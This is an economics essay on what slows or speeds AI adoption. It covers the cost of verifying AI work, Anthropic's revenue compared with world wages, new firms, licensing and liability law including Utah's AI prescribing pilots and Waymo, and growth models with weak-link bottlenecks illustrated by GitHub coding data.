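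A firm may take longer to trust an AI than developers take to make it reliable. Suppose the wholesaler's agent drafts 500 entries a day and a clerk needs two minutes to check each one. Checking them all takes almost 17 hours, or about two clerks' full working days, while checking one in twenty takes 50 minutes. The firm gets most of the saving when it decides to stop checking every entry, which might be long after the agent has become reliable enough.

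How long the firm needs depends on how rare the mistakes have to be. Under a standard statistical rule, if a person checks n cases and finds no mistakes, they can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 3/n. To establish that the agent errs less than once in 1,000 entries, the wholesaler has to check 3,000 in a row without finding a mistake, which takes six working days. For a rate below one in 100,000, it has to check 300,000, which would take a single firm more than two years even if the agent never made a mistake.

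Firms could greatly shorten the wait by pooling results from copies of the same model. If a hundred wholesalers did this, they would have 300,000 checked entries in six days. Human workers don't offer this advantage, because one person's good record is little evidence of how well others will perform. The advantage depends on the firms being willing to share, on their invoices being similar, and on the AI company not replacing the model in the meantime.

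*Some Simple Economics of AGI*, as summarized by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 447*, argues that once machines can do most of the work in an economy, checking their work becomes the central human task. People benefit from that work and keep control of it only as far as they can monitor and verify it. If so, more capable AI could make managers' attention scarcer. An AI that proposes ten sound reorganizations a week gives the wholesaler's owner more to decide than a consultant who proposes one a year. The owner can have another AI check the proposals, but then has to decide how far to trust that AI.

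How long managers' limited attention delays adoption depends largely on how much they are willing to delegate. They already let employees make most decisions without approving each one. An AI they trusted as much would need about as much of their time as an employee does, which is some but not a lot. But a cautious owner might withhold that trust for years, however capable the AI was.

The last two barriers, law and demand, differ from the rest because they lie outside the firm's work. More capable AI can increase the pressure to change a law, since patients and companies lose more when they can't use it, but it can't supply the authority to change the law. Demand is less rigid, because a firm with lower costs can cut prices, and in Byrnes's account a great many capable workers would find new things to make. But if a wholesaler's town buys a fixed amount of groceries, cheaper paperwork would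 mostly lead the wholesaler to employ fewer clerks.

A capable enough AI would therefore remove or weaken most of the barriers within the firm but leave the legal ones in place. This undermines forecasts of decades of delay for ordinary office work, but adoption would not necessarily be almost immediate everywhere, because the remaining barriers could hold it up by delaying a single essential step.

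### AI revenue compared with wages

Patel suggests judging AI's capability by what people pay for it. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year. If AI were as capable as they are, he argues, customers would spend trillions a year on it. In December 2025 he put AI companies' revenue at about one ten-thousandth of that level, and took the gap as a sign of how much capability the models still lacked.

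In the interview with Amodei, Patel put the world's total wages at more than $50 trillion, a round but reasonable estimate, since workers receive roughly half of the world's income. Amodei gave Anthropic's revenue for 2023 to 2025, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) gives the latest figure from a filing with the American securities regulator.

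| Date | Anthropic's annualized revenue | Share of $50 trillion in wages | Wages as a multiple of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | About $0.1 billion | 0.0002% | 500,000 |
| End of 2024 | About $1 billion | 0.002% | 50,000 |
| End of 2025 | $9–10 billion | 0.02% | Over 5,000 |
| 31 October 2026 | About $81 billion | 0.16% | About 600 |

Patel's figure of four orders of magnitude slightly overstated the gap even in 2025, because Anthropic alone was closer than that and had several large competitors. Since then the gap has shrunk about eightfold in ten months. Amodei had guessed that Anthropic's growth would slow somewhat in 2026 from its earlier pace of about tenfold a year. At the earlier pace, revenue would have risen about sevenfold by the end of October, so growth had not slowed.

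The latest figure is a run rate, which scales the revenue of a short recent period up to a full year. Anthropic's revenue from July to September was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year (Dina 2026, *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*). The run rate is higher because revenue has recently grown very fast. Anthropic warns in the same filing that growth may slow sharply (Ehsan 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run*).

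Patel expected AI companies to earn hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. Anthropic could reach that amount years earlier even if its growth slowed a lot, so his short-term forecast now looks too pessimistic. But the other half of his point still holds, because even if the whole industry earned five times as much as Anthropic, that would be less than 1% of workers' pay worldwide.

Revenue is good evidence that customers want a product, because paying is a stronger commitment than answering a survey, and customers who got nothing from AI would eventually cancel. An eightfold rise in revenue in ten months is also hard to reconcile with the idea that legal reviews and slow managers keep firms from buying AI. Revenue is weaker evidence of how deeply firms use it. Some of the money pays for experiments, like the $10 million bill that nobody at one company could explain, and some comes from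 people who use AI outside work.

Revenue has a more basic flaw as a measure of capability, because it depends on the price of AI as well as on how much work AI does. Byrnes guesses that the computing power for an AGI would probably cost well under ten cents an hour. The world's roughly 3.5 billion workers work about 7 trillion hours a year. At ten cents an hour, AI could match all those hours for $0.7 trillion, or 1.4% of current wages. Customers would presumably buy far more hours at that price, so total spending could be much higher. But AI companies might still do a large share of the world's work and earn far less than the people who used to do it.

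This is more likely if, as Patel himself expects, competition between the leading AI companies remains fierce. Competition pushes prices down toward costs, so customers would keep most of the gain. Models that anyone can download and run also do work that never appears in an AI company's revenue.

Low revenue also can't show why customers buy so little, because it could result from AI lacking essential abilities or from firms taking years to use abilities that AI already has. Patel attributes low revenue to missing capabilities because he already thinks that a fully capable AI would spread quickly. The revenue figures are consistent with his argument but don't independently support it. Amodei, who thinks both causes matter, is unsure how many years would pass between the arrival of a fully capable AI and trillions in revenue.

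Researchers could distinguish the two causes by tracking what similar firms spend on AI over time. If spending jumped whenever a better model came out, even at firms that had changed nothing else, capability would be the main limit. If spending rose steadily as firms finished their rollouts, whatever model they used, the main limit would be within the firms. Anthropic's total revenue can't show which is the case, because new models and new customers have arrived at the same time.

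Revenue also doesn't measure profit. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has committed to $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing capacity, and that about half is due by the end of 2030. The company told investors that it was profitable on an adjusted basis in the third quarter. The commitments show how much growth Anthropic expects, and it would find them very hard to pay for if customers' use of AI leveled off.

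### New firms in place of slow ones

AI could also spread through new firms, even if slow firms never changed. A new wholesaler, for example, would have no old stock system to replace and no clerks to retrain. Its founders could design the work around AI agents from the start and hire people only for tasks the agents did badly. If its costs were 5% lower in a business with thin profit margins, older wholesalers would have to copy it or lose customers.

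The process still takes time. Suppose firms of this kind start with 1% of a market and increase their share by half every year, which would be very fast. They would take almost ten years to reach half the market. If they doubled their share every year, they would take between five and six years. But the threat of entry could matter more than entry itself. Established firms might react much earlier, since a rival that takes 5% of the market can already force down prices.

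AGI in Byrnes's sense could speed this up further, because it can found and run companies without waiting for a person to notice an opportunity. Today's AI can't do this reliably, but it can already do some of the programming, bookkeeping and marketing that a small new firm would otherwise have to pay for.

Some evidence suggests that ambitious young firms adopt AI early. Amodei has observed that startups are months ahead of large companies. *AI Adoption in America* (McElheran et al., 2024) used Census Bureau survey data on AI use in 2017 and found that, among young firms, AI was more common in those that had recently raised venture capital, introduced new products or processes, and planned to grow. These firms are a small and unusual group, since most new businesses are shops, restaurants and building contractors that never grow much.

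In the Census figures, large firms are much more likely to use AI than the smallest ones, many of which are new. Large firms can afford specialists and have more tasks where they might use AI. New firms' advantage is mainly in how deeply they can use AI, because they can organize all their work around it. The Census question covers any use of AI, so it doesn't measure that depth.

Past growth is a rough guide to how much new firms can contribute. *Aggregate Productivity Growth* (2001), by Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan, found that about a quarter of total factor productivity growth in American factories between 1977 and 1987 came from new plants replacing less productive ones that closed. Roughly half came from improvements within plants that stayed open.

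In retail, by contrast, a 2006 study by the same economists found that nearly all growth in labor productivity at American stores in the 1990s came from new stores replacing less productive ones. This is the best precedent for rapid change through replacement, since the old stores hardly had to improve. But many of the productive new stores belonged to large national chains, which were established companies expanding with money and a tested method, rather than startups displacing established companies.

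A broader study, *How Destructive Is Innovation?* (2019) by Daniel Garcia-Macia, Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow, found a smaller role for newcomers. They used data on almost all private American businesses outside farming from 1983 to 2013. They concluded that most productivity growth came from existing firms, and that these firms' improvements to their own products mattered more than one firm taking over another's market. They inferred this partly from the modest share of workers employed by firms less than five years old.

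If TFP grows 1% a year and the entry of new firms provides a quarter of that growth, entry adds about 0.25 percentage points. AI would have to triple entry's contribution to add another half a point a year. That would be a large change by historical standards, but it would raise American growth only from 2% to about 2.5%. The estimate assumes that new firms have the same sort of advantage as in the past. If an AI-based firm could do the same work with a tenth of the staff, its advantage would be much larger, and far more new firms might enter and grow far faster than they have before.

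New firms face their own barriers, and AI lowers some more than others. It reduces the money needed to start a software company, because salaries are most of the cost. It helps a wholesaler much less, because a wholesaler needs a warehouse, trucks and enough credit to buy stock. Investors may finance many new wholesalers if the first ones do well, but warehouses take time to build, and competitors may already own the best sites.

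Customers can be slow to switch even when a new firm is cheaper. The supermarkets that buy from the wholesaler may have signed multi-year contracts and connected their ordering systems to its own. If a new firm sells to other businesses, they put it through the same legal, security and budget reviews that Amodei describes, so slow organizations still delay it as customers.

Trust matters most where a failure would be serious and hard to notice in advance. A hospital wants to buy medicines from a supplier with years of safe deliveries, and an insurer may charge a firm more if it lacks such a record. AI can help a new firm do good work from the start, but the firm still needs time to build a record. An established firm can put its name on an AI service immediately, so in these fields a new firm's service may be adopted fastest if an established firm buys the new one.

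Licences limit entry most directly. A new bank needs permission to take deposits, and a new hospital needs licensed doctors even if AI would otherwise let it run with very few people. In these fields, old and new firms face the same legal barrier, so a new firm can use AI more deeply than an old one only as far as the rules allow.

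## Legal barriers and who can remove them

Laws slow firms' use of AI by reserving some work for licensed people, requiring approval before use, making firms pay for mistakes, or leaving firms unsure what they may do. Some of these barriers shrink as AI becomes more reliable, but better AI doesn't change who may legally prescribe a drug. In the finance chiefs' survey, only 4% of firms not investing in AI named legal restrictions as a reason, so these barriers matter most in a few heavily regulated fields.

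Laws that reserve work for licensed people are the hardest barrier for better AI to remove, because they govern who does the work, not how well it is done. A firm can comply by having a licensed person check and sign what the AI produces, but that person's time limits the gain. If a doctor spends ten minutes on a case and needs four to check the AI's version, each doctor can handle two and a half times as many cases, however good the AI becomes. A long record of reliable work by AI can still help reformers change the law.

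When a product needs approval before use, the regulator mainly asks whether it works safely, so a more reliable AI can meet that requirement. The developer still has to collect the evidence, and may have to apply again when it replaces the model.

Liability adds a cost to using AI rather than forbidding it, and that cost falls as the AI makes fewer mistakes. Suppose an AI renews prescriptions for $4 each, and one renewal in 100,000 leads to a $200,000 claim. Claims then cost an average of $2 per renewal, or half the price. If only one renewal in a million led to a claim, the cost would be 20 cents. A reliable AI therefore removes most of this barrier, provided that the hospital, the developer and their insurers know which of them has to pay.

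Legal uncertainty is a separate barrier. For example, it is unclear whether a chatbot that answers a tenant's legal question is practicing law without a license. A court could settle the question, but a better chatbot couldn't. Courts rule only on disputes that reach them, so a ruling may take years if cautious firms all wait for one.

| Legal barrier | Effect of a more reliable AI | Who can remove it |
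|---|---|---|
| Work reserved for licensed people | Leaves it binding, but strengthens the case for reform | Legislatures, state supreme courts, licensing boards |
| Approval before use | Can satisfy the rule once there is enough evidence | The regulator, usually one product at a time |
| Liability for errors | Lowers the cost | Developers and insurers who agree to bear losses, or legislatures |
| Uncertainty about the law | Leaves it in place | Courts, legislatures, or regulators who publish clear rules |

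### The case of legal services

Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, apply the normal technology view to law. They argue that professional regulation, the contest between opposing sides, and the need for human judgment will, by default, keep even advanced AI from getting clients the results they want for less money.

Regulation can keep people who are sued over debts from getting legal help. Debt collection lawsuits in the United States grew from 1.7 million in 1993 to about 4 million in 2013. More than 70% of the people sued lose because they never respond, although many of the suits have no merit. New York offers a check-box form for responding, but it asks whether the defendant wants to invoke "laches", a defense based on the other side's delay in suing. A nonprofit called Upsolve trained volunteers to help people with the form and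 asked a federal court to protect them from the rules on unauthorized practice of law. It won in 2022, but an appeals court threw out the ruling in September 2025. An AI tool could give the same help, but whoever offered it would run a similar legal risk.

LegalZoom, a company that automates paperwork such as trademark applications, has faced lawsuits over unauthorized practice of law since at least 2011. It paid customers and changed its business after a case in Missouri, accepted conditions in North Carolina in 2015, and was back in court in California in 2017 and New Jersey in 2024. The legal uncertainty raised LegalZoom's costs but did not put it out of business. A small nonprofit might not be able to afford those costs.

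Most states also restrict who may own a law firm or share its fees. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield argues this keeps firms small and inefficient. In a 2017 survey she cites, lawyers did only 2.3 hours of billable work in an eight-hour day and spent much of the rest finding clients and chasing payments. They charged about $260 an hour, and Hadfield thinks large businesses with shared billing and marketing could offer the same service for $30 to $50. AI could help with some of this office work without giving legal advice, so part of the saving doesn't depend on changing the rules.

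Once lawyers have adopted AI, competition between opposing sides can limit its benefits. Curl and colleagues distinguish outputs, such as motions and contracts, from outcomes, such as a settled dispute. The outcome of a lawsuit often depends on which side has the better lawyers, so if AI makes both sides more productive, they may just produce more outputs without improving the outcome.

A standard model of contests by the economist Gordon Tullock shows how this could use up the whole saving. Two parties fight over a sum V. One files x motions and the other files y, each motion costs c, and the first party wins with probability x/(x + y). It chooses x to maximize

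V × x/(x + y) − c × x

When both sides do this, each files V/(4c) motions and spends V/4, whatever a motion costs. In a $100,000 dispute, each side spends $25,000 whether a motion costs $5,000 or $500. At the lower cost, each side files 50 motions instead of five.

Curl and colleagues find a precedent in discovery, when the parties to a lawsuit exchange documents. Search software sped up document review, but there were also far more documents to review. Each side could run up the other's costs by requesting too many documents or by hiding the useful pages among useless ones. In cases with more than $250,000 in legal fees, average litigation costs at the 200 largest American companies rose from $66 million per company in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. These figures are weak evidence about the software's effect, as Curl and colleagues acknowledge, because nobody knows what the costs would have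 been without it.

Even if the volume of work stopped growing, judges would still need time to decide cases. The legal scholar Yonathan Arbel roughly estimates that AI will increase litigation two- to fivefold. He calculates that moving all civil legal aid funding to the federal courts would raise their capacity by at most 30%. If filings doubled and capacity rose by 30%, judges who had been keeping up could decide only 65% of new cases. AI might speed up judges too, and an early report from Brazil suggests it already does. But Curl and colleagues want people to keep making the decisions, a preference they describe as a value judgment, and they think the Constitution probably requires human judges in federal courts.

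Some of these obstacles block adoption, and others limit the benefit from it. Rules on unauthorized practice block adoption by keeping clients from getting AI help. Competition between opposing lawyers can speed up adoption, since few would want to do without AI if the other side had it, but it blocks much of the benefit. A survey of law firms could therefore show rapid and deep use of AI while clients paid as much as before. Slow courts also limit the benefit more than the adoption.

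The arms race argument is weakest where only one side has legal help today. Debt collectors, for example, already file lawsuits cheaply, while most of the people they sue have no help. In Tullock's model, a debtor who pays nine times as much as the collector for each motion wins 10% of the time. If AI made the costs equal, the debtor would win half the time, so the two sides' gains would not cancel out. More legal work may also help judges reach the right answer. Curl and colleagues reply that parties often win by making a case expensive for the other side, and that better arguments may not be worth the burden on the courts. They also accept that the arms race does not affect work without an opponent, such as estate planning.

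The objection seems right about access to justice. It matters less for economic growth, because a debtor who wins gains roughly what the collector loses. Court procedure may matter more for growth. If a judge allowed each side only five motions in the $100,000 dispute, the fall in the price of a motion from $5,000 to $500 would save each side $22,500. Curl and colleagues discuss similar reforms, such as having the court appoint neutral experts in place of rival ones.

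### Prescriptions in Utah and taxis in California

Some regulators have already let AI do work that the law used to reserve for people. In May 2024, Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can adjust how an existing rule applies to one AI product for a limited, supervised period, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. In January 2026 the state agreed to let an AI system from the startup Doctronic renew prescriptions. The pilot covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions (*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, 2026). A physician must review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, according to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a summary by the law firm Dinsmore. After that the AI can act alone, and reviewers check a random sample of about 10%.

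TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* covers the first five months, when physicians still reviewed the AI's recommendations. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the rest to a physician. The physicians agreed with 91% of its recommendations and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, before accepting the other 9%. Without their review, about one in 15 requests would have led to a renewal that a physician would have held back. About three months in, the office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, but also no robust evidence of benefits yet.

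The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had heard of the agreement only after the state signed it, and asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused and has since added three more pilots, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). In one of them, which runs until October 2027, an AI from Nolla Health issues initial prescriptions for topical acne treatments. A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the AI prescribes by itself and a physician reviews its decisions daily. If those 500 cases produced no serious mistakes, the state could be 95% confident that the rate of serious mistakes was below 0.6%, which may be low enough for an acne cream but not for a blood thinner.

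Utah can waive only its own rules. In an interview with ASCO AI in Oncology, law professor Sara Gerke asks whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and whether federal law lets anyone but a licensed person prescribe. Liability is also unsettled. Michelle Mello of Stanford finds the Doctronic contract unclear about the company's responsibility if an error injures a patient. A state can therefore lift its rule reserving the work for licensed people and still leave the other three barriers in place.

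Driverless taxis are much further along. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Alphabet's Waymo gave 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September 2026, 50% more than a year earlier. That is about 357,000 a week, or one for every 110 Californians. In August the state's regulator approved an expansion of the service area to 18 counties, up from five in Waymo's previous filing. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, reports that the service was open in 14 US cities by September.

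Permission no longer seems to be the main limit on Waymo's growth in California, where the regulator had approved far more territory than Waymo was ready to serve. Waymo's rides fell 3% from the second quarter to the third, after it had paused freeway driving, and nearly half of its miles were driven without a passenger. But getting to this point took more than two decades, and the approval covers only taxis. Utah took less than two years to go from creating its office to the first pilot renewals, but each pilot also covers only one product.

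### How much work the law reserves

*Analyzing the Extent and Influence of Occupational Licensing on the Labor Market* (Kleiner and Krueger, 2013) gives one of the best-known estimates of how common licensing is. In a 2008 survey, 29% of American employees needed a government license for their job. Licensed workers earned about 18% more than comparable workers, so they received roughly a third of all pay and, if output is proportional to pay, produced about a third of output. More recent figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics put the share of workers with a license at about 22%.

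Either figure overstates how much work the law keeps from AI, because only some of a licensed worker's tasks require the license. The lawyers in the 2017 survey spent 29% of their day on billable work. If only that share of the work in every licensed job required a license, the law would reserve about a tenth of output for license holders. That estimate is probably too low, since nurses and electricians spend much more of their day on licensed work. Many licensed jobs are also manual, and for now the limits of robots do more than the law to keep AI from doing electricians' work.

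Licensing figures also leave out work that anyone may do but that a regulator must approve, such as developing a drug. A tenth to a third of output is therefore only a rough guess at how much output the law could hold up by reserving work for licensed workers. How much this would hold back the rest of the economy depends on how easily other work can replace the reserved work.

### Pressure to loosen the rules and pressure to tighten them

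Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, judge regulation "unlikely" to prevent explosive growth, by which they mean a probability of 10% to 33%. They argue that AI able to replace human labor could multiply output many times over, so governments would have strong reasons to allow it. Governments would also fear falling behind military rivals. As better algorithms and chips made AI cheaper to train, a ban would require ever more surveillance. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore expect AI regulation to be less like the regulation of nuclear power than like nuclear arms control, which hasn't stopped the spread of nuclear weapons.

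Their main historical example is Britain's attempt to keep the technology of the Industrial Revolution to itself. Britain banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but from the 1780s to the 1840s people smuggled out machines and blueprints, and skilled workers left illegally. Britain then gave up the policy. This shows how hard it is to keep a valuable technology from other countries. It is much weaker evidence about whether a country can restrict the technology's use at home. A hospital that let AI prescribe illegally would be easy to find and could lose its license. For uses like this, nuclear power may be the better comparison after all.

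Competition among American states has had mixed results. Arizona and Utah both loosened their rules on who may own a law firm. Lawyers and business groups then asked both states' supreme courts to restrict the new firms, although Utah's regulator had received only 20 complaints. Curl and colleagues report that Arizona's court kept the reform, and the number of authorized firms rose from 19 in 2022 to 136 in 2025. Utah's court tightened the conditions, and the number fell from 39 to 11.

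So the state that made a special effort to let AI prescribe drugs has retreated on legal services. One likely reason is that different bodies control the rules. The state's commerce department approved the prescribing pilots, and the medical board could object but not stop them. The state's supreme court, whose judges are lawyers, sets the rules for law firms. A more reliable AI may therefore get permission sooner in fields where the profession it competes with doesn't write the rules.

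Even successful reforms can spread slowly. In the 1960s, doctors and nurses created the role of nurse practitioner, a nurse who may do some work previously reserved for doctors. About sixty years later, only about half of US states let nurse practitioners work without a doctor's supervision or a formal agreement with one. Seven states have created a similar role below that of lawyer, and ten more are considering it.

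Companies sometimes force legal change themselves. Uber and Airbnb broke local rules, paid the fines and grew until lawmakers had little choice but to legalize what they did. AI companies could do something similar by serving consumers directly, since people can already ask a general chatbot about a lawsuit or a rash. Hospitals, banks and law firms are less likely to do this because they could lose their licenses.

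Public opposition could also lead to new restrictions. In the interview with Amodei, Patel worried that a patchwork of state laws would deprive people of much of AI's benefit, citing a bill introduced in Tennessee in December 2025 that would make it an offense to train AI to give emotional support. Amodei answered that the vast majority of such bills fail. He also thinks regulators in rich countries find it hard to stop a product that is clearly the best available and makes a lot of money. He worries more about drug approval, because AI could discover drugs faster than the FDA can review them, which would lengthen the queue.

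Amodei's point about money applies less well to the professions. Cheaper legal help would benefit millions of people a little, and most of them rarely think about the rules for lawyers. The lawyers who stood to lose would each lose a lot, and they are well organized. An accident could also help professions keep their rules, since one patient's death in a pilot program for AI prescribing might set back similar projects in other states. Most plausibly, routine services whose mistakes do little harm will get exceptions within a few years, but change will take a decade or more where a profession controls its own rules.

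Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate is compatible with waits of that length. They accept that regulation may delay AI's economic impact, and their 10% to 33% is the chance that it blocks explosive growth altogether. Restrictions would have to hold in nearly every country with a sizable economy to block it. Suppose one country with 5% of world output removed all its restrictions and doubled its output every year, while the rest of the world grew 3% a year. World growth would reach 30% after about three years. But the country would need enough chips, energy and raw materials to keep doubling, and it would have to buy many of them from countries still growing at 3%.

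## What adoption lags and bottlenecks do to growth forecasts

Even where the law lets firms use AI freely, its effect on growth depends on how much it raises their output and how fast they adopt it. Suppose every adopter raises its output once, by the same proportion, and adoption follows a logistic curve, an S-shape like that of hybrid corn in Iowa. After t years, the share of the economy that has adopted is

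a = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

where r is the speed of adoption and m is the year when the share reaches one half. If G is the natural logarithm of the factor by which adopters' output rises, AI adds

G × r × a × (1 − a)

to the growth rate. The addition peaks at G × r ÷ 4, when half the economy has adopted. Going from 10% to 90% adoption takes 4.39 ÷ r years.

| Time from 10% to 90% adoption | Peak addition to growth if adopters gain 30% | Rise in adopters' output needed for AI alone to bring 30% growth at the peak |
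|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 1.0 points | 1,300-fold |
| 10 years | 2.9 points | 11-fold |
| 5 years | 5.8 points | 3.3-fold |

A gain of 30% would be far larger than the 1.4% that executives expect over three years. But if adoption took thirty years, that gain would raise annual American growth from 2% to 3% at most. For growth to reach 30% a year at that pace of adoption, AI would have to let the wholesaler sell in seven hours what it now sells in a year.

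The last column depends on how the output of different firms combines. The formula applies if the logarithm of total output rises in proportion to adoption, which is a good approximation for small gains. If total output is instead the sum of adopters' and other firms' output, the peak is r × (√M − 1) ÷ (√M + 1), where M is the factor by which adopters' output rises, and it can never exceed r. With adoption over thirty years, growth would then stay below about 16% a year however large the gain, so explosive growth would be impossible.

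If the share of American firms using AI kept following a logistic curve at the past year's pace in the Census figures, it would take roughly nine years to go from 10% to 90%. Deep use, which brings the larger gains, may spread much more slowly.

### Gains that keep growing

The most important assumption in this arithmetic is that G stays fixed. If AI keeps improving, G rises too, and the addition to growth becomes

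a × (yearly rise in G) + G × (yearly rise in a)

Once everyone has adopted, only the first part remains. If better AI raises G by 0.05 a year, growth will eventually be about 5 percentage points higher, whether adoption takes five years or thirty. If every firm always used ten-year-old AI, output would be 39% lower than without the lag but would grow just as fast.

This only works if firms can get the improvements without starting over, as some can when they rent a model through the cloud. If each new generation of AI required another reorganization, a firm would begin a new adoption curve each time and might still be adapting to one generation when the next arrived.

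Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a paper from Anthropic's research institute, let both the gain and its spread change over time. To a first approximation, AI raises TFP in their model by

labor's share of income × share of tasks AI can affect × share of that work done with AI × gain on that work

where the gain is again a logarithm. They start with AI doing 10% of the work it can affect in mid-2026, a figure based on the Census surveys, and assume different paths from there.

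| Scenario | Share of tasks AI can affect in 2030 | Share of that work done with AI in 2030 | Implied time from 10% to 90% | GDP in 2030, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 20% | 20% | 19 years | 1.6% higher |
| Substantial | 30% | 40% | 9 years | 8.3% higher |
| Extreme | 50% | 60% | 6 years | 32% higher |

Even the modest scenario assumes slightly faster adoption than that of electricity, which took two to four decades to raise productivity. In the extreme scenario, growth reaches 15% a year, about half the threshold for explosive growth. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios and leave out robots, which could matter a great deal after 2030.

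Their equations also show that most of the extreme result comes from fast adoption. If displaced workers all found new jobs at once, GDP in 2030 would be about 43% higher than without AI. (Unemployment reduces the published figure to 32%.) If AI did only 20% of the work it could affect, and everything else in the scenario stayed the same, GDP would be about 12% higher. Slower adoption would therefore remove almost three-quarters of the gain by 2030, though it could still come later.

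### Why unlimited software might add only 2%

Fast adoption can still have a small effect if the work AI speeds up depends on other work that it doesn't. Economists call essential tasks that hold back the rest weak links, and often represent them with a formula that has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

Y = (Σ αᵢ × Yᵢ^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

Y is total output, Yᵢ is the amount of task i that people or machines perform, and αᵢ is the weight of that task. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is one half, the formula works like the total time for a journey with several stages, where making one stage instant doesn't shorten the others.

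Suppose a group of tasks accounts for a share s of all costs and AI makes its supply unlimited. When σ is below one, the terms for these tasks fall to zero, and total output rises by a factor of

(1 − s)^(σ/(σ − 1))

When σ is one half, unlimited software would multiply GDP by 1/(1 − s), where s is software's share of GDP. That share is about 2% in the United States, so GDP would rise by about 2%.

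| Tasks in unlimited supply | Output multiplied by, if σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of costs) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Cognitive work (a third) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Nearly everything (95%) | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

The choice of σ matters more as AI automates more of the economy. It hardly changes the estimated gain from automating software, but with nearly complete automation it determines whether the gain is large or vastly larger. If σ were one or higher, an unlimited supply of any of these tasks would make output infinite.

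Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) sets σ at 0.3. They infer that σ is low from studies of how easily machines replace labor in general, most of which find an elasticity between 0.3 and 0.7. Those estimates include the effect of firms automating more tasks, so σ should be lower. They also note that the share of business income going to the owners of computers and related technology fell from about 4.3% in the late 1990s to 3.0%, even though computing power grew enormously. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms should have spent a growing share of their money on it. Both arguments rely on evidence from past technologies, and σ might be higher for an AI that can do many different jobs.

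The formula also understates the gain, because it holds the amount of all other work fixed and so assumes that the workers AI replaces produce nothing afterwards. Suppose cognitive workers, other workers and capital each receive a third of income, and σ is 0.3. Unlimited cognitive work raises output by 19% if the replaced workers stay idle. If they all moved into the other jobs and did them as well as the people already there, output would rise by about 48%, even without any new machines. The true figure would probably lie between the two for some years, because workers would need time to retrain, for example from accountant to electrician.

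The same formula shows what a lasting legal barrier could do. If the law reserved a tenth of output for licensed people and AI made everything else unlimited, output could rise at most 2.7-fold with σ at 0.3, or tenfold with σ at 0.5. If the law reserved a third of output, the limits would be 1.6-fold and threefold. These limits apply to the level of output, so growth could still be fast for a time. For example, a tenfold rise over ten years is growth of about 26% a year.

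Organizations can also be weak links. *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a Conversable Economist blog post on the work of Charles Jones, who co-wrote both papers above, mentions organizational and political change among the factors that could limit growth. Better AI could remove this weak link only if managers delegated more decisions to it.

### More code and slightly more software

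Software offers one of the first direct tests of the weak-link argument because researchers can observe each stage of production after the code is written. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store code and work on it together. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same calendar week a year earlier, then compared what the two produced afterward.

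The tools came in three generations. The earliest completed lines of code as the developer typed, the next wrote and edited code alongside the developer, and the latest could finish an assignment unattended. For developers who adopted all three, output rose by very different amounts depending on where Demirer and colleagues measured it:

| Measure | Increase |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | About 17-fold |
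| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 180% |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | About 150% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases (versions packaged for use) | 30% |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to the human work that remains at each stage, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to release. Their estimates are consistent with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and human effort at the next. With that elasticity, the simple formula implies that unlimited code would raise output by only 26%, even if writing code made up half the cost of software.

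Some of the narrowing may come from how output is measured. AI often writes longer code than a person would, so a 17-fold rise in lines probably doesn't mean 17 times as much useful work. A release can also contain many more improvements than it used to and still count as one. The study covers mainly public projects, while much commercial software is private. These limitations make the 30% figure uncertain, but they probably don't explain the whole gap between commits and releases.

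Better tools did raise final output. The first generation of tools increased commits by about 40% and releases by about 10%, while all three generations together increased them by 180% and 30%. The stages done by people therefore limited the gain in releases without holding it at a fixed level. An AI that could review code reliably might raise releases much further.

Faster programming might not raise the use of software as much as it raises the number of new apps. Demirer and colleagues looked at four marketplaces for apps and browser extensions. The number of new apps rose overall, but people's total use of new apps in the three months after launch did not increase in any of the four. The new apps may be worse, or users may need more time to find them. People also have limited time for apps, which faster programming doesn't increase.

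### A growth explosion that arrives slowly

Jones and Tonetti extend the weak-link argument to the whole economy and to research. To measure past automation, they had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list tasks that each industry needed throughout the period, then estimate the share that machines performed in each decade. The estimated share for American private business rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. In recent decades, machines have taken over roughly 2% of the remaining human tasks each year.

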